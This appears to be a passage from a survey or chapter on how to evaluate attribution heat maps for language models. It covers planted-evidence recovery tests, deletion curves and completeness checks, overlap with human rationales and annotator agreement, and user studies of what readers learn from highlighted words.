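Another way to test a method is to hide a fact in irrelevant text, ask the model about it, and check whether the map highlights it. Pan and colleagues inserted sentences of the form "The special magic number for X is Y" into essays. They again measured the recovery rate, using the highest-scoring 10% of the prompt. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly, because a model that gets the answer wrong may not have used the evidence.

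In Liang and colleagues' version of the comparison, when the model had to find two numbers for one key, DeltaTrace recovered 78% of the evidence, IFR 58% and FlashTrace 53%. With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered 13.6%, FlashTrace 7.7% and IFR 1.2%. A random ranking would recover 10%, so FlashTrace and IFR did worse than chance. Text other than the planted sentences must have filled their top ranks, perhaps the question, which has to name all eight keys.

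DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace on this task but had a worse RISE score. Masking text other than the planted sentences must therefore also make the response less likely, and a method can do well on one test but badly on the other.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about popular methods, including gradient saliency and gradient times input. They hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in an essay and asked LLaMA-2-7B for the password. For each method they computed a hit ratio, the share of credit that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the final question. Credit given to the rest of the essay counted as error.

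Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the credit went to the irrelevant text. The hit ratio dropped steeply in prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods did hardly better than giving every token the same score. In a heat map from one of the methods, much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words.

Zhang and colleagues also state that misattribution exceeds 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens, but their curves for the existing methods stop at 4,000 tokens. They give the number of methods tested as six in some places and seven in others. They also propose a competing method, Attention Bias Optimization, which looks for the smallest changes to the model's attention that make the chosen output token most likely. They report that it is 10 to 30% more accurate than the others.

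Even if the 90% figure is right, it may mean less than it seems. Suppose 100 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt are relevant and get a score of 10 each, while the other 9,900 get a score of 1 each. The irrelevant tokens then get 91% of the credit, although every relevant token ranks above all of them and the recovery rate is 100%. Gradient saliency rarely gives a token exactly zero, so the small scores add up to more as the text grows. This would mislead an analyst who adds up the scores in each paragraph, but not one who looks at the ten highest-scoring words. The results close to equal scoring are more worrying, because relevant tokens there scored barely higher on average than irrelevant ones.

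The hit ratio also has a loophole. A program that coloured only the final question would score 100% without ever running the model.

The test also assumes that the essay has no influence on the answer. That is reasonable for the essay's content, but it may not hold for every full stop, since models can use tokens without content as attention sinks. Masking those tokens and rescoring "Yin" would show whether the method or the assumption was wrong.

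*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), also a chapter of Sun's thesis, tests whether highlights show how a model used a supplied text. It argues that existing faithfulness metrics have no correct explanations to compare with, so it sets up four scenarios in which the researchers know in advance how the model uses the text. For example, they can supply a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model repeats the passage, its answer must have come from there. The paper tested four methods on five models and four datasets, and MechLight, which derives its scores from the model's internal workings, performed best.

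### Why two papers disagree about variable tracking

Planted evidence gives a clear standard, but researchers still have to decide how to count what a method found. The two papers report very different recovery rates for variable tracking, the task with chains of assignments such as "X2 = X1". In this version, the prompt contains three chains of two links each:

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
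|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| IFR | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| DeltaTrace | | 93.8% |

FlashTrace is more than three times as good as AttnLRP in the first paper but worse than both older methods in the second.

The maps for IFR and AttnLRP were probably the same in both papers, because the papers report matching RISE scores on this task (0.161 for IFR and 0.319 for AttnLRP) and matching recovery rates on the hidden-number tasks. The disagreement must then come from how each paper measured recovery on variable tracking.

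The target can't explain it, because both papers explain the tokens of the final answer. The budget can't explain it either, since both select the top 10%. (For chains of six and ten links, Liang and colleagues raised the budget to 20% and 30%, so those results aren't comparable between the papers.)

The remaining difference is which tokens are ranked. Pan and colleagues rank all the tokens in the prompt, including the instructions and the question, while Liang and colleagues rank only those in the passage that contains the assignments. The prompts have about 1,000 tokens, so the top 10% contains about 100. If most of those come from the instructions and the question, few can come from the assignments, however well the method ranks the assignments within the passage.

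This is an inference, because neither paper gives both counts for the same maps, but it fits the numbers. IFR and AttnLRP gain more than 60 percentage points when only the passage is counted, while FlashTrace gains less than 3, possibly because its hop through the reasoning had already moved credit from the question to the assignments.

Liang and colleagues also ran FlashTrace with three hops instead of one. On the hidden-number tasks, where the papers count recovery in the same way, the extra hops lowered FlashTrace's recovery by one to two points on five of six tasks. They may have hurt its results slightly here too, but they can't explain the reversal.

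Liang and colleagues' count seems the fairer test of faithfulness. The question influences the answer, so a method shouldn't lose points for marking the question as important. Pan and colleagues' count is useful to someone who will look at a map of the whole prompt, because it measures how much of the evidence would stand out.

The two papers also score HotpotQA differently. Liang and colleagues give a method credit only if it selects every supporting sentence within 30% of the text. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 examples, DeltaTrace and IFR on 41 each, and FlashTrace on 36. The top three methods differ by only one example, so their order means little.

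### Broken sentences and fluent replacements

The main objection to deletion tests, also raised against occlusion, is that the model may be reacting to ungrammatical text. The problem is worse in deletion tests because halfway through a deletion curve, half of the eligible tokens are masks.

Comparing a ranking with random ones partly addresses this problem, because masking the same number of random tokens also breaks the text. Nguyen compared integrated gradients with five random orders on OLMoE, masking up to 12 positions. The integrated gradients ranking lowered the target score faster than the random orders for 91% of the response tokens he tested. In the reverse test, called insertion, which starts with masked text and restores the highest-ranked tokens first, it beat the random orders for 78%. But losing a verb damages a sentence more than losing an adverb, so a ranking that happens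 to favour verbs would still have an advantage.

This comparison takes far more computation than making a fast map. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, one 20-step deletion curve needs 21 forward passes, including one for the complete prompt. Five random orders add 19 passes each, because all the curves share their first and last points. The total is 116 passes, or about 700,000 tokens. DeltaTrace makes the map in three passes.

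Fluent replacements answer the objection more directly. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the chosen words unchanged and has a second language model fill the gaps so that the sentence still reads naturally. Half of the new sentences are meant to keep the classifier's original label, and the other half to push it towards a different one. For the second half, the instructions forbid synonyms of important words, because the language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" when the test needs "great". The method avoids free paraphrasing because it changes grammar, tone and vocabulary at once, so nobody could tell which change affected the prediction.

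Mihaila and colleagues designed these replacements for computing scores, but an analyst could also use them in a deletion test. They would work best in the first few steps, because when 95% of the prompt is masked, the second model is effectively writing a new prompt, and the words it adds can themselves affect the answer. There is no direct evidence yet that the resulting scores are more faithful, because they were judged only by their agreement with human annotations.

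Deletion tests may also favour methods built on the same kind of deletion. DeltaTrace compares the real prompt with one in which end-of-text tokens replace everything under study, and the deletion curve ends at exactly that prompt. This very likely helps DeltaTrace, but it can't fully explain its results, because DeltaTrace also led on the hidden-number tasks, where the test masks nothing. Masking isn't enough to do well either. Occlusion of sentences had a worse RISE than IFR on all 13 tasks, although it was also handicapped by giving every token in a sentence the same score. Repeating the deletion test with a different replacement would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on the end-of-text token.

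### When the scores don't add up

Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the measured change in the target score, takes much less computation to check, but it can disagree with a deletion test. On OLMoE, Nguyen's integrated-gradients scores missed the correct total by a wide margin, yet their rankings did well in the deletion and insertion tests. The size of the error was only weakly related to how far a ranking beat random rankings, with correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Rejecting every set of scores with a bad total would have discarded many useful rankings.

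Scores that add up to the correct total aren't necessarily useful either. Nguyen cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods satisfying completeness and a second condition, linearity, can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

The check is still good at catching numerical errors. Nguyen ran his code on a linear model, for which the exact scores are known, and the total was correct to within 0.001%, so a programming error is unlikely to have caused the failures on OLMoE. The check also showed that adding points was worthwhile on Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, where the error fell from 97% with one point to 18% with 256.

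The scores must add up to the right total if an analyst wants to claim that one paragraph accounts for 60% of a response's log-probability. Listing the ten most influential words only requires the right ranking, which a deletion test checks better than the total does.

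## Comparing the scores with the words people mark

If a map passes the checks against the model, the analyst can compare its top words with a human rationale to measure its plausibility. The result depends on the question the annotators answered and on how researchers combine the annotators' marks and measure the overlap.

### What annotators mark

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The plot drags but the lead actor is absolutely wonderful" as positive. Annotators read both the review and the label, then mark the words that justify the label.

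Datasets differ in what they ask people to mark. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers classify about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of the workers classifying a post chose hateful or offensive, workers (not always the same ones) then highlighted words or phrases that could justify that label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two programmers mark the words they considered essential for solving each of 1,138 programming tasks. The same text could well get different marks under the two instructions, because the crowd workers were justifying a decision already made, while the programmers were picking out what someone needs to know to do the work.

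Annotators also differ from each other. Suppose that three of them mark the review like this:

| Annotator | Marked words |
|---|---|
| A | but, absolutely, wonderful |
| B | actor, absolutely, wonderful |
| C | but, lead, wonderful |

A majority vote keeps "but", "absolutely" and "wonderful". The union keeps every word that anyone marked, which adds "actor" and "lead". Averaging scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "wonderful" gets 1, "but" and "absolutely" get 0.67, and "actor" and "lead" get 0.33. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disagreeing Rationales* that majority voting hides reasonable disagreement in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

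### Measuring the overlap

The majority rationale marks three of the ten words. Suppose a map ranks the words in this order: wonderful, drags, actor, lead, but, plot, is, absolutely, The, the. Its top three contain one marked word, "wonderful". The table compares the map with a random ranking.

| Measure | Calculation | This map | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | Share of the top three words that people marked | 0.33 | 0.30 |
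| Recall at 3 | Share of the marked words that are in the top three | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Token F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Intersection over union | Words in both sets, divided by words in either | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | Precision at the rank of each marked word, averaged | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Finding one marked word among three is about what chance would give. A random choice of three words contains at least one marked word 71% of the time, so researchers need many examples to tell whether an overlap score is better than chance.

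Average precision uses the whole ranking. The marked words are in positions 1, 5 and 8, which gives

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{5} + \frac{3}{8}\right) \approx 0.59$$

If "wonderful" dropped from first place to third, the average precision would fall to 0.37, which is worse than chance, while precision at 3 would stay the same.

Token F1 also depends on how many words the map selects. Colouring all ten words would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46, which is higher than this map's F1. Precision also depends on how researchers combine the marks. If they count all five words that at least one person marked, two of the map's top three words are hits. Precision then doubles to 0.67, but the precision expected by chance also rises to 0.50.

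Rank correlation needs graded values from people, such as the averaged marks or the time readers spend looking at each word.

### How far people agree with each other

It makes little sense to expect a map to match people better than people match each other. Researchers often measure this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If two annotators each mark three of ten words and have one in common, they disagree on four words, so $D_o$ is 0.4. $D_e$ is about 0.44, so alpha is only 0.10. Alpha rises to 0.55 if they have two words in common and to 1 if they have all three.

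*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) lists alphas of 0.84 for SST-2, 0.64 for CoLA and 0.46 for HateXplain. SST-2 consists of film reviews, where words such as "excellent" stand out. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and grammatical errors are often harder to trace to particular words.

All three values need some caution. According to the paper's appendix, the values for SST-2 and CoLA come from two people who checked rationales that a language model had proposed, on 195 examples for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA. Two people who check the same proposal will probably agree more than two who start from an unmarked text. The 0.46 for HateXplain probably measures agreement on the labels, because Mathew and colleagues report it just after describing how workers classified the posts and compare it with datasets that have no marked words. Muscato and colleagues give 0.42 for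 the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. In the ten-word example, 0.49 would mean slightly less than two shared words out of three.

Agreement also depends on the instructions. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, agreement between annotators was 61% to 80% at first and rose after guidance sessions and a second round of marking. Kou and colleagues' programmers had a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.68 on the first 20 tasks. After they settled on four kinds of keywords to look for, kappa rose to 0.72 on the next batch. Higher agreement shows that annotators apply the same rule, but the rule may not describe how people reach an answer.

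An analyst can get a ceiling for a map's token F1 by scoring one annotator against another. Annotators A and B each marked three words and had two in common, so their F1 is 0.67. A map with an F1 of 0.60 would then be close to the best anyone could expect.

### Results on classification tasks

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three kinds of explanation with the words people marked. The explanations score single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens). In both tasks, the model has to relate two texts. In SNLI it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in FEVER it compares a claim with evidence. The models were BERT and BART, small models from 2018 and 2019, so the results are mostly of historical interest for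 today's language models.

The table shows average precision in percent for explanations based on integrated gradients, with the matching random baseline in brackets. Sun and colleagues split the pairs into tokens to compare all three kinds.

| Model and task | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 70.7 (76.3) | 73.2 (75.0) | 76.5 (77.0) |
| BERT, FEVER | 61.1 (63.1) | 70.5 (65.9) | 72.2 (67.5) |
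| BART, SNLI | 70.4 (73.3) | 86.1 (75.3) | 82.8 (70.0) |
| BART, FEVER | 57.6 (60.9) | 71.0 (68.1) | 70.2 (69.5) |

Random choices scored above 70% average precision on SNLI, so a score of 70% there is below the random baseline. Sun and colleagues also tested versions based on Shapley values and attention weights. Across all three techniques, single tokens beat their random baseline in only 2 of 12 cases, compared with 8 for token pairs and 7 for span pairs.

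The comparison probably favors pairs somewhat. FEVER has no separate marks for single tokens, so Sun and colleagues took them from the pairs that annotators had marked, which suits explanations made of pairs. The random baselines on FEVER are also several points higher for pairs than for single tokens. Finding the right words was easier than pairing them correctly. The best span-pair explanations for BERT on SNLI scored 78% for the words they contained, but 57% when they also had to match the annotators' pairs.

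The explanations that agreed best with people didn't do best in deletion tests. When Sun and colleagues masked the top-ranked text and counted how often the prediction changed, single tokens did best in 7 of 12 cases, token pairs in 5 and span pairs in none. They attribute this to words that make the spans coherent but don't affect the prediction. But when they kept only the top-ranked text, span pairs did best in 7 of 12 cases. Their conclusion that faithful explanations may be less plausible therefore depends on which faithfulness test they use.

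Mihaila compared twelve existing attribution methods, also on BERT, and found similarly weak agreement. On CoLA, their token F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, while random marking scored 0.39. The margins of error were about 0.05, so the methods may be no worse than chance, but they were clearly not much better. On film reviews, the best method scored 0.35 and random marking scored 0.26. On HateXplain, the best method scored 0.40 and random marking scored 0.29.

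Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, used larger models that generate text to compare attribution with asking the model which words mattered. They tested 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, and MedicalBios, a set of 100 short biographies in which the model had to identify a medical occupation. The table shows the token F1, in percent, of the best attribution method and the best prompt when both selected as many words as the annotators had marked.

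| Model | e-SNLI, attribution | e-SNLI, prompt | MedicalBios, attribution | MedicalBios, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.7 | 50.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | | 55.8 | | 59.3 |
| Random words | 27 | | 22 | |

Prompting and attribution both beat chance. The best attribution method did almost as well as prompting on e-SNLI, but prompting did clearly better on the 100 biographies. GPT-4 Turbo has no attribution scores because its weights aren't public.

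Fayyaz and colleagues also found that the prompted words were generally less faithful than those chosen by attribution. That isn't surprising, because for the comparison with people they told the models the correct label and asked which words supported it. The open models classified only about a third of the e-SNLI examples correctly, which is chance level for three labels, yet they could still name sensible reasons. Their lists therefore seem to reflect what the models had learned about good reasons rather than how they had classified the text.

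Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models' poor classification may also have distorted the faithfulness results. Some models gave every input the same label. Masking words can't change such a prediction, so a deletion test can't be used to distinguish a good list of words from a bad one.

### Programmers' marks and eye movements

Kou and colleagues come closest to explaining a longer response, because their models wrote whole Python functions. They compared the programmers' marks with twelve scoring methods on six models, including GPT-4. One method replaced each word with an alternative proposed by BERT, had the model write the code again, and measured how much the text of the code changed. Another was SHAP, a form of Shapley sampling, with 50 altered prompts.

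For every model and method, they report a mismatch between the scores and the words people mark. The table shows precision at three cut-offs. Figures labelled "open models" are averages over the five models other than GPT-4.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement, open models | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| Gradient times input, open models | 44% | 40% | 36% |
| SHAP, open models | 34% | 33% | 33% |
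| Word replacement, GPT-4 | 33% | 37% | 36% |
| SHAP, GPT-4 | 35% | 34% | 33% |

The precision of a random ranking equals the share of words that people marked, whatever the cut-off. A useful ranking starts above that share and falls toward it as more words are selected. The 20 top-ranked words contained almost 90% of the marked words, so for many tasks they must have included nearly the whole description. This means people marked roughly a third of the words. SHAP's precision stays at that level at every cut-off, so its ranking was probably close to random, possibly because fifty altered prompts were too few.

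Word replacement worked for the open models, but its scores show almost no order for GPT-4. A capable model can write the same program in many ways, so a change in the code's text is a poor measure of a word's influence. Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have developed a different reasoning strategy from programmers, but their data don't show this. With SHAP, GPT-4's top five words matched the programmers' marks slightly better than any other model's, although all six models were probably near chance.

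Models that solved more tasks didn't always agree more closely with people. With gradient times input, CodeParrot had the highest precision of the open models, at 58% for the top five words, but solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. CodeGen had a precision of 46% and solved 24% of the tasks.

Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong programs and concluded that the maps could explain 57 of them, or 27%. In one case, the task specified an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. The map left out "followed by zero or more", and the program required at least one "b". But in 25 of the 57 cases, the map highlighted the right word and the model still misinterpreted it. For example, a model asked for Bell numbers computed factorials, although "bell" was among its top words. Missing words therefore account for only 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%. We can't be sure of even those unless we know how often the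 maps for correct programs also leave out important words.

Eye-tracking records how people read without relying on what annotators say. Researchers treat the time a reader spends on a word as a measure of its importance and correlate it with the model's scores. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, describes mixed results for attention weights and promising ones for gradient saliency. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) compares attention weights with the gaze of people reading language models' responses. Those readers looked at the response, so their gaze can't show which words in the prompt matter to people. Reading time is also an imperfect measure of people's reasons, because they spend longer on long or unfamiliar words whether or not these affect their decision.

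### Short labels and long responses

In nearly all of these comparisons, the model gives a short text a single label. For SNLI, FEVER, SST-2, CoLA, HateXplain and MedicalBios, it chooses that label from a few categories. The programming tasks require longer outputs, but their descriptions average only 30 words, and one map covers the whole function. The newest models in these comparisons are Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the 2026 papers by Mihaila and by Muscato and colleagues still use BERT models.

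None of these studies had people mark the reasons for each part of a response thousands of tokens long. The test on HotpotQA, where crowd workers identified the supporting sentences, comes closer because its contexts are long. But it only checks whether a map finds the evidence for a short answer, so we learn little from it about the steps between the evidence and the answer.

Collecting marks for long responses would take a long time. Kou and colleagues' dataset took 192 person-hours, or about 10 minutes per short task. If marking the reasons for one sentence took equally long, a 250-sentence response would take about 42 hours.

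### Four causes of a mismatch

When a map and a human rationale differ, an analyst can mask the same number of words from each in turn and rescore the response. This separates most of the possible causes of the difference. Separating the others requires changing the unit or the instructions.

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The scores are unfaithful | Masking the map's words has little effect, masking the annotators' words has a large one, and scoring whole phrases doesn't help |
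| The model uses other evidence | Masking the map's words has a large effect, and masking the annotators' words has little |
| The annotators marked a justification | Both sets have a large effect, and the marks move toward the map when annotators look for words that would change their answer |
| The unit is too small | Single words get low scores, but the same method gives a high score to the phrase or pair that contains them |

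Several causes can be present at once. Redundant evidence can also hide an effect, so the analyst should mask both sets together as well.

SHAP's flat precision on the programming tasks seems to come from unfaithful scores, because it's hard to believe that the order of importance inside five different models was random. Running SHAP again with more altered prompts would test this. If the top words changed from run to run, the method would be at fault.

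Fayyaz and colleagues provide evidence that a mismatch can come from the model. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on e-SNLI, which greatly improved its classification, and repeated the comparison with the same methods and the same human marks. The F1 of gradient saliency rose from 37% to 46%, and gradient times input improved by about the same amount. Only the model had changed, so at least part of the original mismatch probably arose because the model was initially poor at the task.

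An analyst can also test a single example by changing a word that people marked. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise mentions "five children", the other sentence says there are ten, and annotators marked both numbers. If the model still predicts a contradiction after the analyst changes "ten" to "five", its answer didn't depend on the numbers.

Annotators who justify a label tend to leave out what they take for granted. Someone explaining "Le chien est noir." might mark "dog" and "black" but not "French", although removing "French" lowered the response's log-probability by 2.6 in the earlier example. A justification can also support the wrong label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes 597 HateXplain posts on which a model disagreed with the human label. Two researchers reviewed them and considered 335 of the labels problematic.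 A map that matched the words marked in those posts would match the reasons for a questionable label.

A unit can be too small when a phrase has a meaning that none of its words has alone. Mihaila gives "over the moon" as an example. Each word may get a low score even though the phrase decides the label. Sun's thesis describes a similar problem in fact checking, where "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. A score for either occurrence can't show that the two match. Pairs did better in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which fits this explanation, but the way the team obtained the FEVER marks makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the choice of unit.

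### Whether explanations need to look plausible

The fourfold diagnosis assumes that a mismatch is worth explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg's position implies that it may not be, since an explanation can accurately reflect the model's reasons even when they look strange. Mihaila takes the opposite view and calls agreement with human rationales a more principled test for high-stakes uses. He argues that deletion tests produce unnatural text and that a model can compensate for a missing word in other ways.

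Mihaila's own method shows why that argument is weak. He trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict from BERT's attention weights which words people would mark. It reached a token F1 of 0.40 on film reviews and 0.47 on both CoLA and HateXplain, higher than any of the twelve existing methods. But a network trained to predict human marks may highlight "wonderful" even when the classifier relied on something else. Mihaila also trained it only on examples that the classifier got right, which left out the cases where an analyst most needs to see a bad reason.

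A map can be useful without matching a human rationale. The earlier map that highlighted "cabinets" was useful, although it would score zero against a person who marked "key". So maps don't have to match human rationales to meet the usual objection to Jacovi and Goldberg, which is that people must still be able to use the explanation, and a faithful map full of punctuation and template markers is hard to act on.

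Some evidence also suggests that overlap with marked words doesn't predict what people find plausible. Kou and colleagues showed 22 programming students three maps for each of eight tasks and asked how well the highlighted words matched their own attention. On a scale from 1 to 7, SHAP averaged 5.13, gradient times input 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. Yet for the same model on the full set of tasks, SHAP's top ten words had a precision of 33%, compared with 41% for gradient times input. The difference may be due to which eight tasks were chosen, but the marks also came from only two programmers and may not reflect what others find convincing. The students also asked to see which parts of the task had led to which parts of the code, which none of the three maps showed.

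## Testing what readers conclude from highlighted words

Readers can learn nothing from a map even when it agrees with a human rationale. If a classifier labels a film review positive and the map highlights "wonderful", most readers would have guessed that the word mattered. A map that highlights "actor" matches the annotators' marks less well, but readers may learn from it that the classifier relies on a word unrelated to praise.

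To find out what readers learn, researchers can give them a task with a right answer. There are four common kinds.

| Task | Example question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a word's importance | How important was "York" to the model? | The score behind the colour |
| Predict the output | What will the model write if "black" becomes "white"? | Running the model on the new prompt |
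| Find an error | What made the model break the instruction? | An error whose cause is already known |
| Decide whether to rely on an answer | Is this answer correct? | The known solution |

Rating importance only tests whether people can read the display, while the other three tasks test what they can do with it. The prediction task needs prompts on which the model does something unexpected, because anyone who knows French can predict "Le chien est blanc." without a map. All three also need a comparison group that sees no map. Many studies set no task and instead ask people whether an explanation seemed clear or helpful, a question with no right answer.

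### How neighbouring words change a word's apparent importance

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested how well people read the colours themselves. They showed 100 crowd workers heat maps of 150 Wikipedia sentences and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first 64 workers saw random colours, and the other 36 saw colours based on the SHAP scores of a real model.

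Random colours are useful because they make a word's colour the only evidence of its importance. If people's ratings also depend on something else, they are misreading the colours.

Jacovi and colleagues found that word length affected the ratings with both random and SHAP colours. Schuff and colleagues had already found in 2022, with restaurant reviews and integrated gradients, that people may rate longer words as more important. This may simply be because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Capital letters, the word's grammatical role and the number of sentences the worker had already seen also affected the ratings in the study by Jacovi and colleagues.

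In the experiment with random colours, the colour of a neighbouring word could change how important a word seemed. In the paper's example, "New York", a strong colour on "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important than its own colour indicated. A strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. A neighbour on the right in the same phrase had no measurable effect.

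These effects were weak compared with the effect of the word's own colour. The test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for any kind of neighbour. These statistics show that the colour's effect was detected much more clearly, but they don't measure effect size. For left neighbours in the same phrase, the estimates spanned about one unit on the statistical model's internal scale, which differs from the 1-to-7 rating scale. For unrelated neighbours, they spanned 0.3 to 0.6 units. Part of these ranges reflects the word's own colour.

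There is fairly good evidence that neighbouring words matter, but not for a rule that would let a designer correct for them. Jacovi and colleagues tested four kinds of neighbour and got p-values of 0.002, 0.038, 0.049 and 0.578. A strict correction for running four tests would leave only the first significant, which is for unrelated words on the left. With SHAP colours, the effect within phrases came from the right neighbour instead of the left. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other.

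People can misread a perfectly faithful map. Suppose "bad" and "particularly" have equal influence on a classifier, and the software gives them the same colour. Some readers will probably conclude that "particularly" mattered more. A deletion test can't detect this mistake, because the scores are correct.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether designers should keep showing importance word by word, but they tested only coloured words, so their study can't show whether another display would work better. One alternative is to give a phrase such as "New York" a single score and colour. That would remove the influence of one word on the other, though readers might then think the phrase more important because it is long. Printing the scores next to the words would let readers check their impressions, but it would clutter the page. Designers could also add a written explanation of the highlighting,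 as two of the studies below did.

### Seeing why a model chose the wrong word

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses heat maps to look for the causes of real errors. In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma.

To find out why, Tan and colleagues compare the comma with "and", a word that would have avoided the mistake. Their target score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, like the earlier one for "noir" and "blanc". AttnLRP then divides this difference among the input tokens. A positive score means a token made the comma more likely relative to "and", and a negative score means the opposite.

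The word "commas" in the instruction should have a clearly negative score. It does in the map for the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the one for Qwen3-0.6B, which apparently gave the instruction too little weight. The sign of this is a missing colour, which readers will notice only if they know which word should have mattered. Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting, and it was the most common one on all four of their benchmarks. The other pattern is giving too much weight to an irrelevant token.

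For each error, the method needs the first wrong token and a replacement for it. Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each response, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. The replacement had to make the response continue correctly, and the wrong token had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as its replacement. Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, mostly because the researchers couldn't find a suitable replacement.

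Two annotators then decided whether each remaining failure was visible in the heat map, only in a more detailed graph of the model's layers, or in neither. The last two columns show how often they agreed before and after discussing their criteria.

| Benchmark | Failures | Suitable for analysis | Visible in the heat map | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | Most | 71.4% | |
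| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% | Most | | |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% | Most | 47.4% | 88.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 91 | 40.7% | Many invisible even in the graph | 50.0% | |

"Most" refers only to the suitable failures. For IFEval, the heat map revealed a cause for between 10% and 21% of all failures. Nobody checked whether the maps could also reveal causes for some of the other failures.

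The mathematical errors show a general limit of heat maps. In one response, the model worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote a 0 where a 1 should have followed. The map can show that the model used the right numbers, but not that it made a mistake in the calculation.

The agreement figures suggest that people need practice to see a failure in a heat map. Two people who guess among three categories with equal probability agree a third of the time, and more often if both prefer the same category. The initial agreement of 47.4% on 19 programming errors may therefore be little better than chance. Agreement on the type of failure, such as underweighting, was also low at first, between 38.9% and 58.3%. After the discussion, it rose to 83.3% on EvalPlus, the only benchmark with figures for both stages. But the annotators had by then agreed on a rule, like the programmers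 in Kou and colleagues' study, and someone who missed the discussion might not see the same failures.

Unlike most users, the annotators also knew which token was wrong and what the model should have written. That knowledge makes it easy to find a plausible cause in almost any map. A stricter test would mix in maps with shuffled scores and count how often annotators claim to see a cause in those maps too.

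There is better evidence that the maps identify tokens that influence the model's output. On 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens one at a time changed the model's wrong output token after an average of 1.7 masks, compared with 3.7 for a plain gradient method. Tan and colleagues report a "fix rate" of 100% for AttnLRP, but the test counts any change of token as a fix, even if the new token is also wrong.

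### What ten developers thought of their maps

In *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ten software developers had 20 minutes to try a tool that colours the words of a prompt. The tool masks one token at a time, has Llama-2 respond again, and scores the token by how much the meaning of the response changes. The developers rated the tool from 1 to 5 on three tasks.

| Statement | Average rating | Agreed or strongly agreed |
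|---|---|---|
| The explanation is reasonable and accurate | 4.2 | 42 of 50 |
| It helped me understand a misclassification | 3.82 | 27 of 40 |
| It can help me shorten a prompt | 4.2 | 16 of 20 |

In one misclassification, the model labelled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive. Most of the map's colour was on "fun movie", with little on the second half of the sentence, and seven of the ten developers found this useful. But they could have guessed the same explanation from the sentence and the wrong label. No group worked without the map, so we can't tell from the study how much the map added.

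The developers also could not know whether an explanation was accurate, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg object to asking people about faithfulness. The developers' answers are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The first author was in the room to help, which may have made the ratings more favorable.

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who cut a programming prompt down to little more than the function's name and a remark about its output. They present this as a success, but they report only the developers' opinions, not whether the model's code still worked. They could easily have tested this by running the shortened prompt and checking the code.

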